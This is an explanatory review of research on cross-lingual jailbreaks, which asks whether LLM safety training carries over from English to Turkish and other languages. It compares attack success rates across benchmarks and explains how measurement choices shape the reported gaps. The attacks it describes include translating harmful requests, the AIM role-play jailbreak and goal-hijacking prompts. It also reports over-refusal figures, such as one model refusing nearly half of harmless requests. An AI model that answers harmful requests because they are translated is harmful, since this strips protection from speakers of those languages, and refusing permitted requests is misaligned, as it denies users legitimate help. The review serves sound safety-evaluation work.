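# Cross-lingual jailbreaks: does safety training carry over to Turkish and other languages?

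## What is a cross-lingual jailbreak, and how is it measured?

A cross-lingual jailbreak is a harmful request that a language model would refuse in English but answers in another language. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can converse in dozens of languages. Their developers train them to refuse to help with things like weapons, fraud or harassment, but most of the examples they use for this are in English. If a model refuses a request in English but answers it in Turkish, Turkish speakers have less protection, and anyone with a free translation tool can get around the safeguard.

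A cross-lingual jailbreak can happen without anyone intending an attack. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, distinguished malicious users, who combine foreign-language requests with hostile instructions, from ordinary people who write in their own language and receive something unsafe. In their opening example, a question about hiding self-harm, ChatGPT answered safely in English and Chinese but unsafely in Thai and Swahili.

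### How models learn to refuse

Developers build a chat model in stages. During pretraining, the model acquires its languages by learning to predict text from an enormous multilingual collection, much of it web pages. Fine-tuning on example conversations then turns it into an assistant. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter, 2025) outlines a typical sequence in which safety training comes last. In its simplest form, developers show the model harmful requests paired with refusals. The other common form uses preference comparisons, which train the model towards the better of two answers to the same request. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) note in *HarmBench* that such procedures often leave a model with a general mechanism for identifying and declining harmful requests.

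The later stages cover far fewer languages than the first. As recently as October 2026, *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag) described safety training as heavily focused on English. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) found that most existing safety data are in English or Chinese. It also looked at 24 top-ranking models whose developers had published a system report. Twenty had wide multilingual support, but only five of the reports described safety training and adversarial testing in several languages. Developers may do such work without reporting it.

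English safety training might still lead a model to refuse harmful requests in Turkish, because it alters the same network that processes Turkish. If the network represents a harmful request in much the same way whatever its language, refusals learned from English examples should carry over to Turkish, which researchers call cross-lingual transfer. If training has tied refusal to features of English text, the model may remain capable in Turkish but fail to refuse harmful requests. Deng and colleagues call this failure "mismatched generalization", a term from Alexander Wei, Nika Haghtalab and Jacob Steinhardt for cases where a model is capable in a domain that its safety training does not effectively cover. Results from other kinds of training don't reliably predict which outcome to expect. Yong and colleagues note that training against toxic and biased text can transfer well between languages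 while refusal training does not, and they list the reason as an open problem.

### Three tests under one name

Papers on multilingual safety report results from at least three different tests, and a result from one is weak evidence about the others.

The simplest test is to translate a direct request, which is a harmful request with no wording added to get around the model's refusal. Only the language changes, so any difference in the model's behaviour probably comes from the language or from a flaw in the translation.

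A translated jailbreak prompt surrounds the request with a role-play story, a set of rules for the answer or some other device meant to defeat refusal, and that device may work well in English too. Deng and colleagues found that ChatGPT answered 0.63% of their direct requests in English unsafely. When they added a popular jailbreak text, the rate rose to 72.06% in English and averaged 80.92% across nine other languages. Most of the increase therefore came from the jailbreak text rather than the change of language, which the multilingual average alone would not show.

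Teams that test jailbreak prompts in other languages also differ widely in what they translate. Deng and colleagues left the jailbreak text in English and translated only the request. When they translated both, the average fell from 80.92% to 58.66%, perhaps because the model understood the jailbreak text less well in the other languages. In one of their two methods, Atil and colleagues rewrote each request as a logical formula and translated only the names in it. In *OpenEthics*, Özen, Çetin and colleagues (2025) applied 36 jailbreak templates to a sample of their prompts and tested the resulting prompts in English and Turkish.

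The remaining test uses prompts that belong to the target culture, because harm depends partly on place. Yong and colleagues explain that in South-East Asia, "banana" is an insult for people of Asian descent whom the speaker accuses of abandoning their culture. A translated set of English prompts is unlikely to include it. A localized prompt is a translated prompt that also refers to local people, groups or events. To compare the two kinds, Neuwinger and colleagues translated the frame of a prompt once and filled it with either generic or local terms, keeping the rest of the wording the same. The two versions succeeded about equally often. But only 40 to 45% of the harmful behaviours elicited by either version were elicited by both, so a test that uses only translated prompts will miss many failures.

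Prompts written from scratch by native speakers are the most natural, but they make it harder to compare results across languages. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) observe in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* that the natively written part of LinguaSafe, a safety test in 12 languages, lacks matched prompts in the other languages, so there are no English results for the same prompts to compare against.

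### Attack success rate and the language gap

Each of these tests yields the same kind of score, the attack success rate (ASR):

ASR = unsafe answers ÷ prompts scored

Mazeika and colleagues define the attack success rate as (1/N) Σ c(f(xᵢ), y). Here x₁ to x_N are the test prompts, y is the harmful behaviour the prompts are meant to elicit, f(xᵢ) is the model's answer, and c is a classifier that returns 1 if the answer carries out the behaviour and 0 otherwise. Other papers call this the unsafe rate or the jailbreak success rate.

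The language gap is a model's ASR in a given language minus its ASR in English on matched prompts. A model with an ASR of 4% in English and 10% in Turkish has a gap of 6 percentage points. A negative gap means the model is less safe in English.

The awkward part of the fraction is what to do with an invalid answer, one that is off-topic or unintelligible and therefore neither a refusal nor useful help. Suppose, to invent an example, that a model receives 100 harmful prompts in English and gives 10 unsafe answers and 90 refusals. On the same prompts in another language it gives 20 unsafe answers, 40 refusals and 40 invalid answers. The English ASR is 10%. The other language has three possible scores:

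| Treatment of the 40 invalid answers | ASR | Language gap |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as safe | 20/100 = 20% | 10 points |
| Leave them out | 20/60 = 33.3% | 23.3 points |
| Count them as unsafe | 60/100 = 60% | 50 points |

Excluding invalid answers can even reverse which language looks safer. In an extreme case, Deng and colleagues tested Vicuna, an open model without specific safety training, and labelled 23.49% of its Bengali answers unsafe, 1.90% safe and 74.60% invalid. In English, the shares were 57.14%, 37.78% and 5.08%. When all answers are counted, Vicuna's ASR is about 34 points lower in Bengali than in English. When invalid answers are excluded, it is about 32 points higher, at 92.5% in Bengali and 60.2% in English.

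Studies handle invalid answers differently. Zhang and colleagues treated them as missing data, which made little difference because only 0.7% of the total were invalid or missing. Atil and colleagues write that they discard invalid answers when reporting unsafe rates. But their rates on a set of 200 prompts are all multiples of half a percentage point, as expected if all 200 stayed in the denominator, so invalid answers were probably, in effect, counted as safe. The same team counted invalid answers as unsafe when it trained a filter for harmful output.

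A model can also get a low ASR by refusing everything, so some studies also report over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that a model refuses. On Neuwinger and colleagues' translated prompts, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B had an ASR of 0.4% but refused 31.8% of harmless requests built from the same templates. Human raters agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels they checked, so the over-refusal figure is probably too high.

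An average over languages can also hide a model's poor performance in a particular language. *All Languages Matter* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2023) tested several models in ten languages, and Yong and colleagues later reworked the scores. On average, 85.6% of ChatGPT's answers were harmless, compared with 82.2% for Google's PaLM-2. But in each model's worst language, PaLM-2 scored higher, with 70.1% harmless compared with 62.6% for ChatGPT.

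### From an English prompt to a percentage

A typical study starts with a set of harmful prompts in English. Researchers translate the prompts, give each version to the model being tested, and have a second language model, called the judge model, label the answers. People then check a sample of the labels.

Each step can be done in more than one way. For translation, Deng and colleagues hired native speakers and had a separate group verify a sample, aiming for a pass rate above 97%. Wang and colleagues used Google Translate and then paid professional translators to proofread the output twice, which changed 15.5% of the material in the first round and 3.4% in the second. Özen and colleagues used DeepL and Google Translate for their Turkish prompts, and four native speakers validated and corrected the output.

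Most teams set the model's "temperature", which controls randomness, to zero and collect one answer per prompt. Zhang and colleagues collected ten at several temperatures, reasoning that a single pass can be noisy.

The studies differ more in how they judge the answers. Deng and colleagues translated each answer back into English and asked GPT-4 to label it safe, unsafe or invalid. Atil and colleagues used the same three labels with GPT-4o but left the answers in their original languages, because this was more accurate in preliminary experiments. Wang and colleagues translated the answers back and asked ChatGPT a yes-or-no question about safety, so gibberish had no separate label.

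In a human check of 1,400 cases, Wang and colleagues found their judge correct 88.5% of the time. Other studies report agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Deng and colleagues obtained 0.86 between GPT-4 and human annotators. Atil and colleagues, who had native speakers annotate 100 answers per language, report 0.86 for English and 0.71 for Turkish. The labels therefore appear somewhat less reliable in Turkish.

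With so many choices left to researchers, figures from different papers are rarely comparable. Mazeika and colleagues counted at least nine distinct set-ups in earlier work on automated attacks. They also found that changing the permitted answer length alone could change the ASR by up to 30% under the older method of scoring by key phrases. *SafetyPrompts* (2024), a systematic review of open safety datasets, found evaluation practices "highly idiosyncratic". It is therefore safest to compare languages within one study, because we learn very little from comparing one paper's Turkish figure with another paper's English figure.

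### What the main prompt sets contain

Studies repeatedly use four sets of prompts. HarmBench and AdvBench are English sets that other teams translate, while MultiJail and XSafety were designed to be multilingual.

| Set | Size | Harm types | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 510 behaviours | 7 categories | English |
| AdvBench | 500 harmful strings and 500 harmful instructions | No fixed categories | English |
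| MultiJail | 315 prompts per language, 3,150 in all | 18 | English, Chinese, Italian, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean, Thai, Bengali, Swahili, Javanese |
| XSafety | 2,800 prompts per language, 28,000 in all | 14 | English, Chinese, Spanish, French, Bengali, Arabic, Hindi, Russian, Japanese, German |

HarmBench's seven categories are cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons and drugs, copyright violations, misinformation, harassment, illegal activities and general harm. Of its 510 behaviours, 200 are self-contained "standard" requests. The rest concern copyrighted text (100), depend on an accompanying passage (100) or need an image (110). Cross-lingual studies tend to use only the 200 standard requests. Atil and colleagues count 58 of these about illegal activities, 40 about cybercrime and 34 about misinformation, with fewer in each of the other categories.

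*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), by Andy Zou and three co-authors, introduced AdvBench, whose themes include profanity, threats, discrimination, misinformation, cybercrime and dangerous advice. Multilingual studies use its instructions. Atil and colleagues count 520 of them, slightly more than the round number in the original description.

Deng and colleagues assembled MultiJail from 15 prompts in OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and 300 from a collection of attempted attacks that Anthropic had published. XSafety, by Wang and colleagues, is larger and more varied. Thirteen of its fourteen categories come from a Chinese safety set, from which the team removed sentences tied to China. Six categories consist of "instruction attacks" such as role play, and another is a multiple-choice test of common sense about physical safety. An overall XSafety score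 therefore combines results on direct requests with results on prompts closer to jailbreaks, so it can't be used in place of a MultiJail score.

Neither multilingual set includes Turkish, so the Turkish evidence has to come from teams that translated HarmBench and AdvBench, as Atil and colleagues did, or that built their own material. Özen and colleagues prepared 1,790 prompts each in English and Turkish on several ethical topics. Only 174 of these are plain safety prompts, and the jailbreak portion draws on 12 of them.

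### Resource levels

Researchers usually sort languages by resource level, meaning how much text and how many language tools exist for each. Deng and colleagues sorted them by their share of CommonCrawl, a public archive of web pages that supplies much of the pretraining text for language models. A language with more than 1% of the archive is high-resource, one with between 0.1% and 1% is medium-resource, and one with less than 0.1% is low-resource. By this rule, Vietnamese is high-resource, while Bengali, which Deng and colleagues say has 285 million native speakers, is low-resource.

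These grades are approximate because a language's share of the web can differ from its share of a particular model's training data. Chinese is high-resource by its share of CommonCrawl, but Wang and colleagues report that it made up only 0.13% of the pretraining data for Meta's LLaMA-2, which would barely qualify as medium-resource under the same cut-offs. The amount of text in a language also doesn't indicate how many refusal examples a developer included in that language.

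Papers differ on how to classify Turkish. Deng and colleagues do not include it even in their longer list of 30 graded languages. Atil and colleagues, who drew on that grading, class Turkish as medium-resource, along with Arabic and Korean. Özen and colleagues, who compare it only with English, call it low-resource. A claim about "low-resource languages" therefore may not cover Turkish, depending on which classification the writer uses. Turkish is also morphologically rich, meaning it expresses much of its grammar by changing the form of words, but this is separate from how much Turkish text exists.

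## Where did the claim that other languages are less safe come from?

The claim rests mainly on three papers that appeared within weeks of each other in autumn 2023. Researchers already knew that disguising a request in Morse code, a cipher or base64 (which turns text into an unreadable string of characters) could get it past a model's refusals. The three teams tested whether translating a request into another human language could do the same. They relied heavily on the June 2023 versions of two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 (which the papers call ChatGPT) and the stronger GPT-4.

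### The 79% figure

Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, translated 520 harmful instructions from AdvBench into 12 languages with Google Translate. They gave each version to GPT-4 without any jailbreak text, translated the answers back into English and labelled them by hand. An answer counted as a success for the attacker if it stayed on topic and either encouraged the harmful aim or proposed at least one step towards it. The other labels were "reject" and "unclear". "Unclear" covered nonsense, misreadings and answers with nothing useful in them. They calculated the success rate over all 520 prompts, so unclear answers in effect counted as safe.

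In English, GPT-4 gave a harmful answer to 0.96% of the requests, or 5 out of 520. For low-resource languages the headline rate was 79.04%, but GPT-4 did not reach that rate in any single language. It is a combined rate, which simulates an attacker who tries the same request in several languages and succeeds if any one of them works:

combined ASR = (1/N) Σᵢ maxₗ sᵢₗ

Here sᵢₗ is 1 if prompt i receives an unsafe answer in language l and 0 otherwise, and the maximum runs over all the languages in the group. The combined rate is at least as high as the highest single-language rate. Two languages with an ASR of 50% each have a combined rate of 50% if the same prompts succeed in both, and 100% if no prompt succeeds in both.

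| Group | ASR in each language | Mean | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-resource | Zulu 53.08%, Scots Gaelic 43.08%, Hmong 28.85%, Guarani 15.96% | 35.24% | 79.04% |
| Medium-resource | Bengali 13.27%, Thai 10.38%, Hebrew 7.12%, Ukrainian 2.31% | 8.27% | 21.92% |
| High-resource | Hindi 6.54%, Arabic 3.65%, Mandarin 2.69%, Italian 0.58% | 3.37% | 10.96% |

The combined figure for low-resource languages is 26 points above the rate for Zulu, the highest of the four, and more than twice their mean. If successes in the four languages were statistically independent, the combined rate would be 1 − (0.4692 × 0.5692 × 0.7115 × 0.8404), or about 84%. The actual 79% is not far below that, so a request that failed in one language often worked in another. The combined rate matters for a determined attacker with a translation tool, but the relevant figure for a Zulu speaker who asks once is 53%.

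The comparison with English is also uneven because it sets four attempts against one. Several English wordings of each request would have been a fairer baseline. The same problem affects the claim that translation matched or beat the best jailbreak prompts. AIM, a popular role-play prompt, succeeded 55.77% of the time in English, slightly more often than Zulu and much less often than the four languages combined. Still, a plain request in Zulu came surprisingly close to AIM.

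About two-thirds of GPT-4's answers in Hmong and Guarani were unclear, often because it just named the language or translated the request into English. It refused 4.62% of the time in Hmong, compared with 17.12% in Zulu, so Hmong's lower attack success rate (ASR) is due more to the model's poor command of the language than to refusals. Without the unclear answers, the ASR for Hmong rises from 29% to 86%.

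It is less certain how dangerous the successful answers were. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce the 43% result for Scots Gaelic and found the answers generally vacuous or incoherent. The original paper printed the beginning of an answer about explosives, but when Souly and colleagues read full GPT-4 answers, they found no usable information on explosives. They also point out that 24 of AdvBench's 520 prompts ask for bomb-making instructions, so the percentages give extra weight to one kind of request. These findings weaken the claim that GPT-4's answers would have helped an attacker, but they don't show that it refused in Scots Gaelic.

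### Ordinary users and deliberate attackers

Deng and colleagues first ran a pilot that tested ChatGPT on 15 prompts in each of 30 languages, not including Turkish. The average unsafe rate rose from about 11% in high-resource languages to 55% in low-resource ones. With so few prompts, a single answer changes a language's unsafe rate by almost seven percentage points.

For the main study they built MultiJail and tested both ChatGPT and GPT-4. In what they call the unintentional scenario, they gave the models the translated requests as they stood, as an ordinary user might. These are the unsafe rates:

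| Resource level | Language | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | English | 0.63% | 0.95% |
| High | Chinese | 2.22% | 3.49% |
| High | Italian | 2.86% | 2.54% |
| High | Vietnamese | 7.94% | 4.76% |
| Medium | Arabic | 6.03% | 3.49% |
| Medium | Korean | 9.84% | 3.81% |
| Medium | Thai | 18.10% | 5.08% |
| Low | Bengali | 28.25% | 12.70% |
| Low | Swahili | 7.94% | 6.35% |
| Low | Javanese | 8.57% | 11.43% |

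The average rate of unsafe answers in the three low-resource languages was 14.92% for ChatGPT and 10.16% for GPT-4, against 4.34% and 3.60% in Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese. These averages are the source of the often-repeated finding that low-resource languages are about three times as likely to yield harmful content. The comparison leaves out English, in which ChatGPT gave only two unsafe answers and GPT-4 only three. Compared with English, the low-resource rates would be roughly 24 and 11 times as high, but one or two more unsafe English answers would change those ratios a great deal.

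Bengali accounts for much of ChatGPT's low-resource average. Without it, the average falls to 8.26%, below the medium-resource average of 11.32%. GPT-4's low-resource average depends less on Bengali and is still 8.89% without it.

When Deng and colleagues repeated the ChatGPT test with machine translation, the average unsafe rate rose only from 10.19% to 11.15%. Machine translation therefore probably explains little of the effect, at least in these nine languages.

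For the intentional scenario, the team attached the jailbreak prompt AIM, in English, to each request. GPT-4's unsafe rate was 28.25% when the request was also in English and averaged 40.71% in the other nine languages. ChatGPT's rates were much higher, and they too rose outside English, by about nine points. Resource level now made little difference. GPT-4 averaged 40.21% in high-resource languages, 37.14% in medium-resource languages and 44.76% in low-resource languages, while ChatGPT was slightly safer in low-resource languages than in the others. Deng and colleagues suggest that the jailbreak text largely determines how the model responds.

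Deng and colleagues also calculated combined rates, which count a prompt as successful if it worked in at least one language. With the AIM jailbreak text attached, the combined rate for GPT-4 across nine languages was 79.05%. Yong, Menghini and Bach obtained almost exactly the same figure, but the match is a coincidence, since their requests had no jailbreak text. For direct requests in the three low-resource languages, Deng and colleagues' combined rate for GPT-4 was only 22.86%.

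Both teams tested the same version of GPT-4, but one got 22.86% and the other 79.04%. The choice of languages probably explains most of the difference. The teams' prompts and labelling also differed, but their results on Bengali were nearly the same, at 12.70% and 13.27%. Languages classed as *low-resource* vary widely in how much online text they have. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026), which still uses Deng and colleagues' cut-off of 0.1% of CommonCrawl, puts Swahili's share at 0.0095% and Zulu's at 0.0011%. A rate for one set of low-resource languages therefore can't be applied to the rest.

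### A wider set of models

Wang and colleagues used XSafety to compare four models, and each had its lowest unsafe rate in English.

| Model | English | Average of other languages | Safest other language | Least safe language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 1.0% | 15.9% | Chinese, 8.1% | Bengali, 37.4% |
| PaLM-2 | 10.3% | 18.7% | Russian, 14.1% | Japanese, 29.9% |
| LLaMA-2-Chat | 14.6% | 23.6% | French, 16.8% | Hindi, 36.5% |
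| Vicuna | 6.0% | 33.4% | French, 9.4% | Bengali, 81.6% |

These results extended the claim beyond OpenAI's models and low-resource languages. ChatGPT's unsafe rate was 13.7% in French and 14.7% in German. The test itself may explain why these rates are so much higher than those for Italian or Chinese in the other two studies. The hardest category across languages was the multiple-choice test of common sense about physical safety, where a wrong choice may show weaker understanding rather than a failure to refuse. The second hardest was "goal hijacking", in which the prompt tells the model to ignore a question and repeat a harmful statement.

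Human annotators confirmed the gap by labelling 4,000 answers from ChatGPT and LLaMA-2 in eight languages, covering five of the categories. They judged 2.3% of ChatGPT's English answers unsafe, compared with an average of 8.5% in the other seven languages. The judge model's figures were 2.0% and 10.4%, which overstated the gap by about two points. For LLaMA-2, the gap was about 15 points by either count. A later, smaller test of Claude-3 and Gemini had similar results. Claude-3's unsafe rate was 6.2% in English and between 15.5% and 18.5% in Chinese, Hindi and Bengali.

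The figure of 81.6% for Vicuna in Bengali deserves more suspicion, because Wang and colleagues' judge model may have counted many gibberish answers as unsafe. It had no label for invalid answers, and Deng and colleagues labelled most of Vicuna's Bengali answers invalid. Yong and colleagues' survey of the field cites the figure as an example of unsafe behaviour that an average would hide.

### A slope or a step?

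Deng and colleagues reported that unsafe content increases as the availability of a language decreases. This is true of ChatGPT's averages for the three resource levels, but not of the individual languages. ChatGPT had the same unsafe rate in Swahili as in Vietnamese, and more than twice that rate in Thai. GPT-4's average unsafe rates for high- and medium-resource languages differ by half a percentage point, or fewer than two prompts out of 315, and its rate rises sharply only in the low-resource group.

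The other studies don't show a steady decline either. Yong, Menghini and Bach found GPT-4 less safe in Hindi, which they class as high-resource, than in medium-resource Ukrainian. Wang and colleagues found that 14.7% of ChatGPT's responses were unsafe in German, compared with 9.2% in Arabic. For GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, they list German as 1.47% of the pretraining data and Arabic as 0.03%. ChatGPT's own training mix is not public.

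The languages a developer trains on may matter more than how much text exists in them. Deng and colleagues also tested SeaLLM-v2, an open model built for South-East Asian languages. Among three low-resource languages, its unsafe rate was 6.03% in Javanese, which it was built for, but 26.03% in Bengali and 30.48% in Swahili.

In an early follow-up, *The Language Barrier*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024) machine-translated AdvBench prompts and gave them to GPT-4. In Turkish, 1% of its relevant answers were harmful, about the same as in German, Italian and Dutch. They classed Turkish as one of nine high-resource languages, where the harmful rate was between 0% and 2%. In the low-resource languages, it was between 25% and 38%. The study had no medium-resource group, so its results can't show whether safety declines gradually. The rates also exclude irrelevant answers, which makes the low-resource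 figures look higher. In Igbo, for example, 38% of relevant answers were harmful, but only 72% of answers were relevant, so about 27% of all answers were harmful.

### How later writers used the numbers

Together, these studies showed that models from 2023 refused harmful requests less reliably in most other languages than in English, and much less reliably in some low-resource languages. Later writers often cite them for claims that go beyond these findings.

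The meaning of the 79% figure has changed the most as others have repeated it. The original paper counts an attack as successful if it works in any of the languages tried, but its abstract gives the figure without this rule, which appears only in the body. *AlbanianLLMSafety* (2026) says that translation into low-resource languages "bypasses GPT-4's safety guardrails 79% of the time". BGR's *ChatGPT 'Hack' That Used Uncommon Languages To Get Banned Info* gives about the same rate for "these rare languages". A reader of either would reasonably expect four out of five requests in Zulu to succeed.

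*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the 79% with high-resource languages that "remain below 15%". The 79% is a combined rate, while the 15% limit comes from a statement about individual languages. The combined rates are 79% for low-resource languages and 11% for high-resource ones, and the rates for single languages are 16–53% and 1–7%, so the gap is wide on either basis. The paper also repeats the threefold difference as a general finding about low-resource languages, though that figure comes from direct requests to two OpenAI models in six languages. It cites Shen and colleagues for a decline in safety as resources decrease, but a comparison of only two groups can't establish that trend.

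The original papers also sometimes claimed more than their evidence supported, particularly about causes. In their abstract, Yong, Menghini and Bach attribute the weakness to unequal safety training data, but they had no access to GPT-4's training data. They acknowledge in their limitations section that they showed how translation gets past the safeguards, but not why.

The researchers told OpenAI about the problem before publication, and BGR later reported that the company seemed to have fixed it. BGR's writer based this on a single answer from ChatGPT, which is too little evidence for a claim about hundreds of prompts in several languages. The percentages from 2023 can't show whether the problem is fixed either, because OpenAI has replaced both models several times since.

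## How large is the gap in recent models?

The size of the gap now depends heavily on the model and the language. *TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on harmful requests translated into seven African languages. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 gave unsafe answers about two percentage points more often in these languages than in English. For Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller Anthropic model, the difference was 30 points.

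Broader studies differ even on the overall attack success rate (ASR). Neuwinger and colleagues found average ASRs between 0.4% and 13.7% for translated requests, while *Global Security Blind Spots* (Migone, 2026) reported rates between 21.9% and 44.4%.

### One set of requests in 60 languages

Models with safety training often refuse to translate harmful prompts, which makes a large multilingual test hard to build. Neuwinger and colleagues avoided this problem in their dataset, MSafeTemp, by removing the harmful content before translation. They started with the 200 standard requests in HarmBench. Google's open model Gemma-4-31B replaced the words that made each request harmful with labelled blanks, such as one for an illicit substance, then translated the template and filled the blanks in the target language. A second model checked the template, the translation and the finished prompt. Each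 request had three wordings per language and up to five sets of fillings per wording, for up to 15 harmful prompts per language.

Gemma also filled the blanks in the same templates with harmless terms to produce harmless prompts, and with local names to produce localized prompts. Together these make 216,486 prompts in 60 languages, including Turkish.

The team repeated the process in 44 languages with 500 prompts from WildGuardMix, an existing safety dataset. Nearly all of those prompts use adversarial framing, so they are closer to jailbreak prompts than to direct requests.

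In the table below, the English columns give the ASR on the original English prompts, and the translated columns average over the other languages.

| Model | HarmBench, English | HarmBench, translated | HarmBench, over-refusal | WildGuardMix, English | WildGuardMix, translated | WildGuardMix, over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5% | 0.4% | 3.5% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 17.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 31.8% | 0.4% | 0.5% | 45.1% |
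| Gemma-4-31B | 6.5% | 4.2% | 3.2% | 0.8% | 3.2% | 7.5% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.0% | 13.7% | 4.6% | 2.8% | 10.7% | 6.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.0% | 5.3% | 7.7% | 6.7% | 5.6% | 12.8% |
| Apertus-8B | 8.5% | 10.1% | 10.2% | 4.3% | 10.5% | 12.2% |
| Apertus-70B | 8.5% | 13.0% | 5.3% | 3.2% | 14.2% | 7.5% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 0.0% | 1.9% | 25.1% | 0.7% | 2.8% | 29.6% |

Qwen3.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS kept an ASR below 1% throughout. Olmo, from the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, is the clearest case of a failure that an English test would miss. It gave no unsafe answers to the 200 original requests but had an ASR of 13.7% after translation. With no failures in 200 requests, the true rate could still be up to about 1.5%, so chance doesn't explain the rise. The first two Apertus models also became less safe in nearly every language. The study's three authors helped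 build Apertus, a Swiss family of open models, so they had no obvious reason to make it look bad.

Meta's Llama showed the opposite pattern. Its ASR fell from 13.0% in English (26 of 200 requests) to 5.3% after translation. Llama may be better at refusing in other languages, but it may also understand them less well. MSafeTemp counts only unsafe compliance, so the ASR could fall if Llama misreads requests and gives answers that are useless to an attacker.

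The difference between the English and translated columns reflects changes in wording as well as language. The English figure uses the original wording of each request, while the translated figure averages over many versions with different wording and template fillings. Such changes affect how often models give unsafe answers even within one language. Templates that broke a model with some fillings but not others accounted for 60 to 100% of all unsafe answers, and testing only one filling per template would have missed about half of the templates that could break a model. On WildGuardMix, paraphrases also broke each of the seven models compared more often than the main translation did. A gap of a point or two, such as Apertus-8B's on HarmBench, could easily come from wording.

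The models used to write and grade the test also overlap awkwardly with the models tested. Gemma-4-31B wrote the prompts and was one of the models tested. The judge model, GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, belongs to the same family as GPT-OSS-20B, and Neuwinger and colleagues warn that it may have favoured that model. When they had two judges from another family grade 5,000 of the answers, the direction of the main results did not change. Native or fluent speakers of 11 languages also rated a sample of prompts 4.43 out of 5 for naturalness and agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels.

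### Low ASRs and refused harmless requests

GPT-OSS-20B over-refused heavily on HarmBench and even more on WildGuardMix, where it refused nearly half of the harmless requests. Apertus-v1.5-8B also combines a low ASR with frequent refusals. Its translated ASR on HarmBench is 1.9%, compared with 10.1% for the earlier 8B model, but its over-refusal rate is 25.1%, up from 10.2%. Some of these refusals may be reasonable, given the raters' doubts about the "harmless" labels, but that applies equally to every model in the table.

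Qwen3.5-27B achieved a low ASR without refusing as many harmless requests. It refused only 3.5% of the harmless HarmBench variants. It refused far more often when a harmless request looked like an attack, rejecting 17.0% of the WildGuardMix variants and 31.1% of harmless requests inside standard jailbreak texts.

Although Apertus-v1.5-8B was cautious, its ASR was 24.6% when Neuwinger and colleagues put localized harmful requests inside those texts. The two older Apertus models reached about 31%. The ASR was 16.6% for Olmo, 10.3% for Llama, 2.0% for Gemma, and 0.2% or below for Qwen3.5 and GPT-OSS. The test has no English version, so it can't show a language gap, but it does show that a model can refuse most direct requests in many languages and still be easy to jailbreak in them.

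### Do localized prompts make attacks stronger?

To localize prompts, MSafeTemp first had Gemma write a "cultural card" for each language, listing local groups, organizations, events and public figures. A judge model then checked whether any of these fit a template's blanks. It accepted only 27% of the HarmBench templates, which left 9,463 localized prompts in 58 languages.

In paired comparisons, local names lowered the ASR for five of seven models on HarmBench and six of seven on WildGuardMix. The name of a real extremist group may make a harmful request easier to recognize. Apertus-8B was an exception, with an average ASR of 12.2% on localized HarmBench prompts and 10.1% on translated ones.

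Localized prompts are still worth testing because they often expose different failures from the generic versions. Of the failures that occurred with only one version, about 45% were with local names. But the words filled into a prompt matter so much in general that a second set of generic terms would probably have exposed some new failures too. The study therefore gives good evidence that one set of prompts is not enough, and weaker evidence that culture is the reason.

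### Why Migone's rates are so much higher

Migone tested ten widely deployed models in English and 78 low-resource languages. The published figures of 21.9% to 44.4% are not ASRs. They are averages of a conditional measure, the bypass rate, which includes only the prompts that a model answered safely in English:

bypass rate = prompts safe in English but unsafe in the other language ÷ prompts safe in English

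The bypass rate sensibly aims to isolate what an attacker gains by translating a prompt. If a model answers the same 20 out of 100 prompts unsafely in English and in Zulu, its Zulu ASR is 20%, but its bypass rate is correctly 0% because translation gained the attacker nothing.

The trouble comes when failures are partly random. Suppose instead that a model gives an unsafe answer to 20% of prompts in any language, with no connection between its answers in one language and another. For 100 prompts, the expected results are:

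| | Unsafe in the other language | Safe in the other language | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe in English | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| Safe in English | 16 | 64 | 80 |

The attack success rate (ASR) is 20% in both languages, so the language gap is zero. Yet the bypass rate is also 20%, because 16 of the 80 prompts with safe answers in English got unsafe answers after translation. This rate leaves out the 16 prompts whose answers changed from unsafe to safe. Asking the same model the same English questions a second time would also produce a "bypass" rate of 20%. A useful baseline would therefore be the rate at which safe English answers become unsafe when researchers repeat or reword the prompt in English.

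The more often a model fails in English, the more its bypass rate could overstate the language gap. A rate of 21.9% is compatible with no gap if the model's English ASR is at least 18%, but it implies a gap of at least 16 points if the English ASR is 5%. In models that are reliably safe in English, rates as high as Migone's would therefore reflect a real weakness in other languages.

The choice of measure also can't explain the whole difference between the two studies. A bypass rate can't exceed the ASR in the other language divided by the share of prompts that the model answered safely in English. Olmo answered every HarmBench prompt safely in English, so its maximum bypass rate there equals its ASR in the other language, 13.7%. Across both halves of MSafeTemp, the highest maximum for any model is about 15%, well below the bottom of Migone's range.

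Differences in language must account for some of the rest. All 78 of Migone's languages are low-resource, while MSafeTemp's average includes high-resource ones too. The models also differ, since Neuwinger and colleagues tested only open ones. A company page, Welo Data's *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (2025), reports a similar spread between models. Unsafe rates were 20 to 25 points higher in low-resource languages than in English for its most vulnerable group of models, and about 15 points higher for a "moderate" group. These are differences from English rather than conditional rates, so the random failures in the example above would not inflate them. However, Welo Data sells multilingual data services and has a commercial interest in the problem.

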